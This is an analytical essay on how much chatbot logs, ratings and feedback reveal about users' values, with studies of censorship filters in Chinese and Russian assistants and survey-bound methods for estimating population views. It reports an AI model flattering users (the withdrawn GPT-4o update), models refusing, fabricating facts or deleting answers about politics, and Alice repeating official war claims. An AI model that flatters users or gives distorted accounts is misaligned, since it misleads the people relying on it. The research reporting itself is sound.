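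Fear can distort ratings even if everyone who leaves one is honest. Suppose 100 readers like an answer, 20 dislike it, and a tenth of each group would normally rate it. That gives ten thumbs-ups and two thumbs-downs, so 17% of the ratings are negative. If half of those who would have pressed thumbs-up are too afraid to rate the answer, the negative share rises to 29%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

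The simplest remedy is to let people choose from a short list of reasons after a thumbs-down. Having a model guess the reason is less reliable. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), users picked their own reasons for being dissatisfied, and a model then tried to predict them. It was often right that a user was dissatisfied, but it gave "insufficient detail" as the reason too often. Such a model could easily misclassify a political objection as a request for a longer answer.

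### How often values decide a choice

People rarely mention values when they explain why they preferred an answer. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers and commented on their choices. They looked only at conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used a model to sort the comments by reason, with some comments giving more than one. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and agreement with the user's values in 11.4%.

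Even among the quarter of answer pairs that differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of comments mentioned values. Values may have influenced a larger share of choices, since people don't always know or say why they chose an answer. Still, an analyst who treats every choice as a statement of values will usually be wrong.

A thumbs-up on a political answer that presents both sides also reveals almost nothing about which side the user is on. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that gave a paragraph to each side scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side.

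Ratings of one-sided answers are stronger evidence of a person's values, but still limited. Answers written from the conservative side scored 0.74 among conservatives and 0.48 among liberals. If we treat these scores as chances of approval and start with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, someone who approved has about a 61% chance of being conservative (0.74 ÷ 1.22).

Some low ratings in the same study did express values. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides". Others found it dehumanising when the AI weighed costs and benefits on a moral question. Stray and colleagues required a written explanation with each rating. Without the explanations, these ratings would look the same as low ratings given because an answer was generic or oversimplified.

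### The flattering update that testers liked

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that a developer can misread users' approval. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it explained that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers.

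OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured flattery specifically, and some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because early users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to block a release over such concerns even when the ratings are good.

People may enjoy each flattering answer and still not want an assistant that flatters them. A thumbs-up records only their reaction to one answer, which is why OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

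Ratings are also useless for comparing opinions when a model flatters its users. Suppose a model tells nationalists that Taiwan belongs to China and tells their opponents that it doesn't. Both groups press thumbs-up, which shows only that the model agreed with them. The wording of their questions would be better evidence of what they think.

### Complaints and corrections as a training signal

Written feedback contains more information than a button click, but it is hard to find and use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations from two collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They marked each message in which a user praised an answer, rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for missing information. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

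They then used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. In the conversations they had fully labeled, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. An analyst who uses such a tool in several languages should check its accuracy in each, because a tool that misses more complaints in Persian than in Russian will make Iranians look easier to please than they are.

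The team also checked whether refusals explained the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. But they are probably much more common on political subjects, so a refusal could still have caused the Taiwan rating. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused. Their praise shows that they got what they wanted, but it shows little about their wider values.

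To test whether complaints could improve a model, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once with only the original request. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 conversations and tested them on short questions and on longer, more complex ones.

Including the complaints gave mixed results. With WildChat data, Vicuna's score on the short questions rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On the complex questions, complaints lowered the score in all four comparisons, with the largest drop in Mistral's score, from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation the team offers is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

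Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the idea that user feedback is too noisy to use. They had models improve 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

They then looked at cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem. When an AI judge compared the large model's two answers in these cases, it preferred the corrected one just 34% of the time. Liu, Zhang and Choi also relied on AI judges, so they may have underestimated the value of complaints. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI judge to decide whether a problem had been fixed, and that judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats.

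Their way of selecting feedback matters even more for a study of values, because it removed the complaints most likely to show what a person values. They kept only the 47.9% of complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and discarded personal ones, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This selection makes sense for improving a general model.

### Why the mix of tasks is weak evidence

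Feedback is ambiguous, and what people ask about is also limited evidence of their values. Most requests are practical, and in countries where access is blocked, programmers make up an unusually large share of users.

Suppose 60% of conversations from China and 20% of those from Brazil are about coding. In both countries, 5% of the remaining conversations are about caring for parents. Such conversations then make up 2% of the total in China and 4% in Brazil, so Brazilians appear twice as concerned about their parents. If coding conversations are excluded, the share is 5% in both countries.

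Even a fair comparison of topics would mainly show what people need help with. A daughter who has always known that she will look after her mother has no reason to ask whether she should, while her brother, who is looking for a way out of it, may ask every week. Someone who judged their values by counting topics would wrongly conclude that he cares more about family duty.

### What Anthropic's "Values in the Wild" measured

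Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* is the best-known attempt to find values in chat logs. It used 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. A model discarded the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. Claude then listed the values expressed in each remaining one, and the researchers identified 3,307 different values in Claude's answers and 2,483 among users.

The study was mainly about Claude. The researchers counted any value Claude stated or implied in its answers, but to protect privacy, they counted users' values only when users stated them explicitly. For example, if someone planning a reunion wrote that they wanted to strengthen family bonds, the researchers counted "family bonds" as a value. They didn't infer from a question about a cheap campsite that the user wanted poorer relatives to be able to come.

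The most common user value was "authenticity", found in 3.8% of conversations, followed by "efficiency" and "clarity". Authenticity came up most often when people wanted marketing copy, fiction or help with their careers. Someone who asks for an authentic advertisement is saying how the advertisement should sound, and may not care much about authenticity in life.

How often the model identified any user values depended on its instructions. When asked to list users' values, it found none in 54.9% of conversations. When asked how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found none in 35.7%. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but they couldn't check with the users. Yun and colleagues were able to ask their participants directly, in two-hour interviews with each one after several weeks of chats.

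This method can't produce a list of Chinese or Iranian values. The researchers didn't divide users by country, and Anthropic bans use in China and Iran. They also reduced every value to a short English label, so the Chinese word *xiao* and the English phrase "family support" might be grouped together, although *xiao* implies a duty to one's parents that the English phrase doesn't.

Adding country labels would not be enough, because Claude behaves differently in different languages. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) compared 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude expressed more warmth in Arabic and Hindi and more concern for accuracy in English and Russian, after the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. If Russian speakers complained more often about harsh criticism, the cause could be that Claude gave harsher answers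 in Russian.

Users can also pick up the model's words. When Claude supported a user's values in the 2025 study, it expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases, but the researchers didn't record who had mentioned the value first. An analyst trying to identify the user's own values should therefore give most weight to what the user wrote before the first answer.

### Stronger evidence within the logs

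#### Reasons that people volunteer

The reasons people give for a position are better evidence of their values than the position itself. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to answer difficult questions and rank the values behind their answers. One participant from China and one from Singapore both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, so a count of positions would have grouped them together. But the Singaporean emphasised accuracy, while the participant from China emphasised public safety and social order.

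The same applies to the person in Shiraz who asked about inheritance. "She has looked after us for ten years" and "the law is unjust" are both reasons to leave a daughter an equal share, but only the second is an objection to the law. Reasons that users volunteer are especially useful because the users didn't have to come up with them to satisfy a researcher. Users can still give such reasons tactically, for example by mentioning a sick mother to get more help.

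#### Dilemmas about family and work

Someone who asks for advice on choosing between a promotion and caring for a parent often explains what is at stake on both sides, but such conversations are rare. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a model check the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations from WildChat. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict between values. At that rate, a researcher would need about 217,000 conversations to find 500 such conflicts.

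The rate may be higher today. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Counting dilemmas that emerge later in a conversation would also raise the rate.

How a person resolves a dilemma about work may reveal little about their views on the law. In the four Asian countries, people gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and rights (0.201 to 0.153), but gave independence much more weight on choices about their own lives (0.361 to 0.115). General questionnaires were little help in predicting these priorities. They identified which of two values a person would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst should therefore report values for a particular kind of situation instead of giving a country one score.

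#### Corrections of the model's moral assumptions

Suppose a woman in Wuhan asks how to fit her parents-in-law into a small flat, and the assistant advises her to set boundaries and find them a place of their own. She replies, "I didn't ask whether they should live with us. Of course they should." Her reply is strong evidence of her values, because she rejects the assistant's view instead of repeating it and takes the trouble to say why.

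The analyst still has to separate the user's own values from her account of local custom. If she had written "here, parents live with their son", she might have been describing a rule she dislikes. Yao and colleagues asked participants separately about their own values and their community's, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same.

#### Choices between answers that differ in one respect

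Developers often ask users to choose between two answers, but the answers are usually too alike for the choice to reveal much about the user's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) tested this with 21 models and 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's choices between hand-picked answers varied widely, from traditional and religious to secular. The models' English answers were almost all secular and emphasised self-expression. When a model wrote four answers to the same question, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

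A religious user in Iran who sees two secular answers can only choose the better-written one, and an analyst may count that choice as evidence of secular values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%. A Meta team used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons, and people explained their choices in 44% of them.

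Answers that express different values usually also differ in length and style, so a person's choice between them may not reflect their values. A company could reduce this problem by writing two versions of an answer that differ in only one sentence. A young woman who asks about moving to another city for work might see one version with advice to ask her parents' permission and another with advice to let them know. The company should randomise the order of the versions. It should also test only volunteers, because each choice adds to a record of what a person believes.

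### When a difference in values is really a difference in language

Comparisons between countries also need an adjustment for language, because models write better in some languages than in others. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers put the same questions to several models in different languages. An AI judge consistently rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether bias against Hindi explained the low Hindi scores, the researchers translated some answers. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

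Suppose a company asks 1,000 volunteers in Iran and 1,000 in Russia whether a man should turn down a job abroad to stay near his ageing parents. Each volunteer chooses between advice to stay and advice to go. If 65% of the Iranians and 55% of the Russians prefer the advice to stay, the sense of family duty would appear to be stronger in Iran.

The model writes a new pair of answers for each person in Persian or Russian. Native speakers who don't know what anyone chose then judge which answer in each pair is better written. In Persian, the advice to go often reads like a clumsy translation from English.

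| Better-written answer | Pairs in Iran | Pairs in Russia | Iranians who chose "stay" | Russians who chose "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" | 600 | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Neither | 300 | 800 | 55% | 55% |
| "Go" | 100 | 100 | 33% | 33% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% | 55% |

When the two answers are equally well written, 55% of people in each country choose "stay". The ten-point gap exists because "stay" was the better-written answer in 600 of the Iranian pairs but only 100 of the Russian ones.

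The Bradley–Terry formula used in preference training can make the same adjustment if the analyst adds a term for writing quality:

P("stay") = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + q × d)).

Here d is 1 if "stay" is better written, −1 if "go" is, and 0 if they are equally well written. The number q measures how much the writing matters, and v measures how strongly people favour staying when the writing is equally good. With v = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the formula gives the 75%, 55% and 33% in the table. The analyst estimates v separately for each country and compares the two results.

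With only 300 evenly matched pairs in Iran, the company could miss a real difference of less than about seven points in that row. The judges' own values could also affect the result. If Persian readers who believe in family duty find the advice to stay more graceful because they agree with it, the adjustment will remove part of a real difference. The company could test for this by having judges with opposing views on family duty rate the same pairs.

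## What domestic chatbots can reveal about their users

People in China who use a foreign assistant are a small and unusual group, so even a correctly interpreted rating from one of them is weak evidence of the wider public's values. Domestic assistants reach far more people. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than half the population was using generative AI by the end of June 2026. The count comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use.

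CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) describes the 602 million generative AI users it counted in December 2025. That total includes anyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, even someone who tried Doubao once.

| What people use generative AI for | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Getting answers to questions | 76.0% |
| Making or editing images and videos | 47.8% |
| Writing or editing text | 37.6% |
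| Work summaries, minutes and slides | 32.5% |
| Help with everyday life | 30.6% |
| Entertainment | 30.1% |
| Writing code | 10.8% |

*截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (千龙网, 2026) gives the newer count of 700 million users, but its figures for the four most common uses match those from the December survey to the decimal point. They were probably carried over from that survey, so they may not describe people who have started using generative AI since.

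Only about one in nine Chinese AI users writes code with AI, whereas coding is the most common task in Claude conversations. The first figure counts users and the second counts conversations, and one programmer can have hundreds of conversations, but the comparison still suggests that Chinese AI users are a much broader public than Claude's users. Students make up 30.1% of the Chinese users, and people who are retired or out of work make up 14.0%. But people aged 60 and over are 15.4% of China's internet users and only 5.1% of its AI users, and only 1.3% of its AI users work in factories.

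No single company has data on all these people. In May 2026, Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million (TechNode, 2026). Those figures add up to 679 million, but only 499 million people used any app of this kind, so many people must split their questions between assistants.

In another CNNIC survey, covered by China Daily (2025), more than 90% of users named domestic models as their first choice. The true share is probably high, but anyone who preferred ChatGPT would have had to say so to a state body.

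### The path of a question through a Chinese service

The best account of what happens to a sensitive question is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026), from Censored Planet, a research group at the University of Michigan. In March 2025 the researchers tested the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service, which let them read text that the servers had sent but the web page didn't show.

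A question can pass through five stages:

1. The user signs up, often with a code sent to a mainland phone number. Phone companies tie these numbers to identity cards, so the account leads back to a named person.
2. A filter checks the question. If it objects, the user gets a stock message and the model never answers.
3. The service may search the web. Some services can stop the process during the search or just after it.
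4. The model writes an answer. Its developers may have trained it to refuse certain subjects or to repeat the official position.
5. Another filter reads the answer as it appears and can delete it halfway through.

One of Ablove and colleagues' examples was the prompt "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." The service found pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch and began to describe security cameras and detentions in Xinjiang, but the output filter stopped it and left only a warning about inappropriate content. When they asked Qwen in English who the leader of China was, it named Xi Jinping before the filter replaced its answer in the same way.

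Baidu-Chat blocked 76% of the questions in simplified Chinese at least once, Kimi 49%, DeepSeek 38%, Qwen 30% and Doubao 6%. The researchers counted only blocks by the filters, not refusals by the model itself, so Doubao may answer less freely than its low figure suggests. They also connected from outside mainland China. They found no important differences when they checked in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but people on the mainland could face stricter filters.

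Companies that register a model with the Chinese internet regulator must submit at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update them at least weekly, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. The group tried several chatbots in August 2025, just after police in the city of Jiangyou had beaten protesters. DeepSeek's answer about the protests began to appear, then vanished entirely. When the group entered "Jiangyou police beat people", Baidu's Ernie instantly produced what looked like a prepared text calling the claim inaccurate.

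### Refusals and errors in 145 political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

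They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the essential facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and had been arrested. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | About 36% | About 22% |
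| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) and GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | Between 6% and 10% |

BaiChuan and ChatGLM made serious errors about as often as the American models and differed from them mainly in how often they refused. DeepSeek did worse on both measures. Some of the errors were fabrications. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for demanding political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

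Chinese training data could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet. If that were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should do much better in English. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap was also much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu therefore suspect that companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with the law, though they say their comparison can't prove it.

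The researchers tested the models through APIs, so people who use the apps may get different results. The models are also old now. In a newer test, Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, which suggests that the pattern has lasted.

### How censorship changes the record

Input filters remove people from the ratings. Imagine 1,000 people ask a domestic assistant how to stop officials from taking their farmland. A filter blocks 400 of them, and 450 of the other 600 are satisfied with the cautious answer they get. The company would measure 75% satisfaction, although only 45% of the people who asked were satisfied. None of the 450 saw an answer that explained how villagers elsewhere had organised and won, so their approval can't show that they would have preferred the cautious one.

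Some people will approve of an answer because they don't know what is wrong with it. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo could give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist. Well-informed users would notice the error, but they may have asked only to test the system. Pan and Xu expect censorship to do more harm to people who are less aware of it, and those people would probably also leave the most misleading ratings.

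Blocks can also teach users what not to ask. If 40% of the people who ask political questions each month are blocked, and half of those stop asking them, the number asking will fall by a fifth every month. Of 1,000 people, 512 would still be asking after three months, even if none of them had lost interest in politics. The threat of losing an account could speed this up, since the services may suspend people who keep asking forbidden questions.

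Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect, but the companies could measure it. Ablove and colleagues found that input filters blocked the same questions nearly every time, while output filters were inconsistent. In 349 cases, a service's output filter blocked a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five attempts in only 29 of those cases. Whether the filter blocks an answer often depends on how the model words it, so two people who type the same question can be treated differently more or less by chance.

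A company could follow both groups. If 30% of the people who got an answer asked another political question within a month, but only 21% of those whose answer was deleted did, the deletion would have discouraged about three in ten of the people who would otherwise have asked again. The comparison would work only for a person's first encounter with the filter, since people who have encountered it before may already be avoiding the subject.

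Other users disguise their questions. The name Jiangyou sounds much like the Chinese word for soy sauce, so people wrote about the "soy sauce" incident. The China Media Project found that Ernie and Kimi interpreted the phrase correctly and gave some information, while DeepSeek refused to answer. A program that sorts conversations by topic might file such questions under cooking. An analyst could catch some of them by looking for ordinary words whose use jumps after a protest.

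The weekly keyword updates also make trends hard to interpret. If questions about a bank failure fall by half in a week, the public may have lost interest, or the company may have added the bank's name to its keyword list. An analyst would need a dated copy of the list to tell which.

A company can keep a much fuller record than the user sees. On Ernie Bot, some questions make the previous conversation disappear from the user's history, but Baidu may still have a copy. Doubao attaches a risk code from 0 to 13 to conversations, and Qwen labels the questions it lets through with topics such as "Politics" and "Censorship". If companies keep blocked questions with these labels, they have a list of what people wanted to know and couldn't find out. That list would be among the best evidence in the domestic record, and also among the most dangerous to the people in it.

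### Alice and GigaChat

Yandex's Alice and Sberbank's GigaChat give Russian developers access to many people who never use a VPN. Alice also runs on smart speakers, which households often share, whereas a phone app usually has one user. A kitchen speaker may record a father's question about mortgages, a child's request for a song and a grandmother's question about her blood pressure under one account. An analyst who treats the account as one person would attribute all their interests to a single user.

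Russian law lets the security services obtain such records directly. It covers services that people use to send, receive or process electronic messages, a definition broad enough to include a chatbot. The Yarovaya amendments of 2016 required these services to store messages for up to six months, and records of who sent them and when for a year. They must give this material to the FSB, the domestic security service, along with any keys needed to decode it. In 2019 the FSB demanded keys for Yandex's email and cloud storage.

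Signing up has also become less anonymous. Since December 2023, Russian sites that register people in Russia have had to use a Russian phone number, a state system or a Russian-owned login service. A cautious user has good reason to assume that their questions to Alice can be traced to them.

There is less evidence about how Russian chatbots answer political questions than about how Chinese ones do. GigaChat has a stock reply that conversations on some subjects are temporarily restricted. In January 2026 the research group Policy Genome published an audit of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. Alice tended to refuse in English and to repeat Kremlin claims in Russian. It also replaced a correct answer about the killings in Bucha with a refusal, much as Qwen and DeepSeek delete their own answers. The audit is too small to give a reliable refusal rate, but it shows that a Russian user's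 approval has the same weakness as a Chinese user's.

An analyst of the Russian record might also mistake silence for agreement. A user who doesn't object when Alice repeats the official account of the war may have wanted only a date for a school essay, or may have decided that arguing with a Russian company's chatbot wasn't worth the risk.

### Iran's domestic services

Iran's domestic chatbots matter most when foreign ones are unavailable. During the shutdowns of 2026, people who had lost ChatGPT turned to services such as GapGPT, so the domestic logs from those weeks should contain messages from more ordinary people than the foreign logs do. But many of these users had no choice, and they were writing during a crackdown to companies that Iranian courts could easily act against. A rise in use during the shutdowns would therefore not be evidence that Iranians had come to trust these services.

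Some Iranian chatbots pass questions on to foreign models, which complicates the foreign company's records in the same way as resellers do.

### Who can see these records

The companies that run the chatbots see the most user data, and sometimes other companies receive some of it too. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Kimi sent user and session identifiers to an analytics service owned by ByteDance, the company behind the rival assistant Doubao. Baidu-Chat included the full text of questions in the requests it used to check that a visitor was human. Researchers who want to know where a Chinese user's words end up also have to check which other companies receive data from the app.

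Regulators can inspect the services too. China's internet regulator audits how models answer sensitive questions, and police have obtained private chats in a criminal case. The public doesn't know whether officials routinely read conversations, but the belief that they might is enough to make users censor themselves.

Leaks and published statistics are two of the three main sources available to outsiders, and all three are poor. Leaks, such as DeepSeek's exposed database, contain real conversations, but the people in them never agreed to be studied, and every new copy puts them at greater risk. Published statistics are safe for users and cover many people, but they only report categories as broad as "answering questions".

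The third source is chats that users share. People tend to post chats that are funny, moving or outrageous, and a screenshot of an answer that disappears is far more likely to spread than one of a recipe. A collection of shared chats would make Chinese users look much more preoccupied with censorship than they are. It would also leave out anyone who found the subject too dangerous to post about.

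Researchers can question the models from abroad, as both American teams did. They can learn this way what obstacles users face, but nothing about who the users are or what they think.

### Family, moral and health questions

Everyday conversations may be the most useful part of the domestic record, because the filters mainly target politics and the users are much closer to the general public than people who get past the firewall. *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (Cao, 2026) reports that about 184 million people in China used AI as a personal assistant at the end of 2025. Health services also have large audiences, with more than 30 million monthly users for Ant Group's app alone, according to company figures cited by CNNIC.

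Some of these questions directly involve values. A woman in Henan, for example, might ask whether to tell her father he has cancer when her brothers want to keep the diagnosis from him. She might write that "he has the right to know", a reason she would probably give her family too, or she might weigh the same facts differently and write that "he'll lose hope". Few people would expect the police to care about either answer. A foreign assistant's log could contain the same question, but it would more often come from someone like a software engineer in Hangzhou.

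Wider reach alone improves the estimate only a little. Doubao's 382 million monthly users are about 27% of China's population. If they differed by 20 percentage points from everyone else on whether to tell the father, an estimate based on Doubao would be wrong by about 15 points (0.73 × 20), compared with 19 points for data on people who get past the firewall. The domestic data is better mainly because its users are likely to differ less from other people.

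Everyday subjects can be political too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. Family life is more sensitive than tourism because the Chinese government wants people to marry and have more children. A domestic model may therefore steer a woman who would rather stay single towards marriage, and her polite reply would be poor evidence of her wishes. Questions about a hospital scandal or a contaminated vaccine could trigger the filters.

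A researcher inside a company could check each topic for censorship before using its conversations, for example by asking the company's assistant and a foreign one a few hundred everyday questions about it and comparing how often each refuses and which advice it favours. Censorship is unlikely to have shaped the conversations much on topics where the two assistants behave alike. Where they differ, the researcher can still use what people wrote before the assistant's first answer. People may leave some things out of even those first messages, such as an affair with a local official, because their phone number is attached to the account.

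Comparing logs from domestic and foreign chatbots is also informative. If users of both worry about caring for their parents and give similar reasons, the finding probably doesn't depend on censorship or on who can afford a VPN. If only the domestic users have this worry, the first explanations to rule out are differences in age and occupation between the two groups.

### Models that people run themselves

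Many Chinese models are free to download, and people who run one on their own computer leave no record with its developer. The download doesn't include the service's filters, although the model usually keeps the refusals it learned in training. The China Media Project notes that developers can't update a copy that someone is running locally, so new keywords don't reach it.

Download counts are a bad substitute for the missing record, because one download may serve an entire company or sit unused on a laptop. If a business such as Yandex runs the model for its customers, the customers' questions go into its logs.

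Probably few people run models themselves, which takes a good computer and some technical skill, but those who do may have the most to hide. Someone in Chengdu could ask Doubao about recipes and a model on their own laptop about the Party, and they would seem uninterested in politics in Doubao's log. In Iran, anyone who downloaded a model before the January shutdown could have kept asking it questions throughout, without any company or ministry knowing.

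## Estimating what a whole population thinks from the users one can see

Foreign and domestic logs each leave out much of the country's population. Suppose a company knows which users are really in the country, has removed the state operators and has read everyone else's answers correctly. It finds that 80% of these users think parents should leave as much to their daughters as to their sons. It now wants to know what share of the whole country agrees.

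### What the data show without any assumptions

Support in the population is an average of two groups:

support = (share visible × support among the visible) + (share missing × support among the missing).

The company knows every figure on the right except the last, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Setting it to 0% gives the lowest possible support, and setting it to 100% gives the highest.

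If 80% of the users a company can see agree with a statement, the share of the whole population that agrees depends on the people it can't see. If the visible users are 3% of the population, a low estimate of VPN use in China, that share could be anywhere from 2.4% (0.03 × 80), if nobody else agrees, to 99.4% (2.4 + 97), if everyone else does. The company has then learned almost nothing. If the visible users are 74.4% of the population, the share of Iranian internet users who relied on VPNs or similar tools in June 2026, support lies between 59.5% and 85.1%, and the company could say that most people agree, whatever the missing people think.

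The economist Charles Manski published this reasoning in 1989, reviving an idea that survey statisticians had dropped in the 1950s because the limits were often too wide to be useful. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the range between the limits an identification region. Its width equals the share of people who are missing, so collecting more conversations from the same users doesn't narrow it.

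Ordinary polls have the same problem. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) discusses an American poll that tried to call more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, or about 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, but without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters assume that these people resemble similar people who do answer, and the election result later gives them some idea of how wrong they were, but a chatbot company has no comparable check on its estimate of what Chinese people think about inheritance.

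If the company has to publish a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, which minimizes the largest possible error. That would be 72% in the Iranian case, with an error of up to 13 points, and 51% in the Chinese case, with an error of up to nearly 49 points.

### Why the real limits are wider

Many VPN users never open a foreign assistant, so both shares are at best upper limits on the share of people who appear in the company's data.

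The Iranian figure also leaves out people who aren't online. An official quoted by Iran International said about 23% of Iranians over 15 don't use the internet. VPN users would then be about 57% of that age group, and support could be anywhere from 46% to 89%, so the company could no longer be sure of a majority. Microsoft roughly estimates that 12.6% of working-age Iranians use any AI. Even if all of them used this assistant, support could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

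Most of the company's own users won't have given an answer either. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, propose using the text of conversations to learn about people who left no rating. Suppose a model labels as satisfied 90% of the people who pressed thumbs-up and 20% of those who pressed thumbs-down. If it labels 55% of the people who left no rating as satisfied, about half of them probably were, because 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. In tests on customer-service conversations, this approach made the range about 89% narrower.

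The method works only if the model misreads people who didn't rate answers as often as it misreads people who did. Fear could make those error rates differ, since someone too frightened to rate an answer may also write so guardedly that the model misreads them. The method also provides no evidence about people who never used the assistant.

### Reweighting by age, education and city

The usual way to get a more precise estimate is to reweight the data, so that groups who are rare among the users but common in the country count for more. These figures are invented:

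| Group | Share of visible users | Share of population | Support among visible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, graduate in a large city | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Under 40, everyone else | 25% | 35% | 72% |
| 40 or over, graduate in a large city | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| 40 or over, everyone else | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Weighting the last column by the users' shares gives the original average of 80%, while weighting it by the population's shares gives 63%. The company has assumed that, within each group, people missing from the data think like those included.

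Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each person in the bottom row now counts five times, so 1,000 users provide only about as much information as 330 people chosen at random.

GAMAAN, a research foundation in the Netherlands, reweights surveys of Iranian VPN users in this way. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) describes a survey that reached people in June 2026 through three circumvention tools, almost all of them through Psiphon. Of the 31,450 respondents in Iran, 67.9% had a university education, compared with 25.6% of literate people aged 15 and over. A third lived in Tehran province, almost twice its share of the population, and fewer than a quarter were women. Only 8.1% were under 30, compared with 28.4% of the population, so a sample of VPN users isn't necessarily young.

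Maleki weighted the answers by age, sex, education, province and whether people lived in a town or a village. This reduced the share of respondents in work from 50.8% to 36.2%, close to the official 36.6%, even though Maleki didn't weight by employment. The effective sample size after weighting was about 6,211.

### When curiosity or politics drives both access and opinion

Weighting by age, sex and education worked for estimating employment because these traits explain much of who has a job, but they may explain much less of who holds which opinion.

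Suppose that among 1,000 people from the bottom row of the table, who are 40 or over and aren't graduates in a large city, 200 are curious about life abroad. If 60% of the curious people and 20% of the other 800 favour equal inheritance, true support in the group is 28%. But the curious people are much more likely to get a VPN, so the visible users are 30 curious people and 10 others. Of these 40, 20 favour equal inheritance, which gives the 50% in the table.

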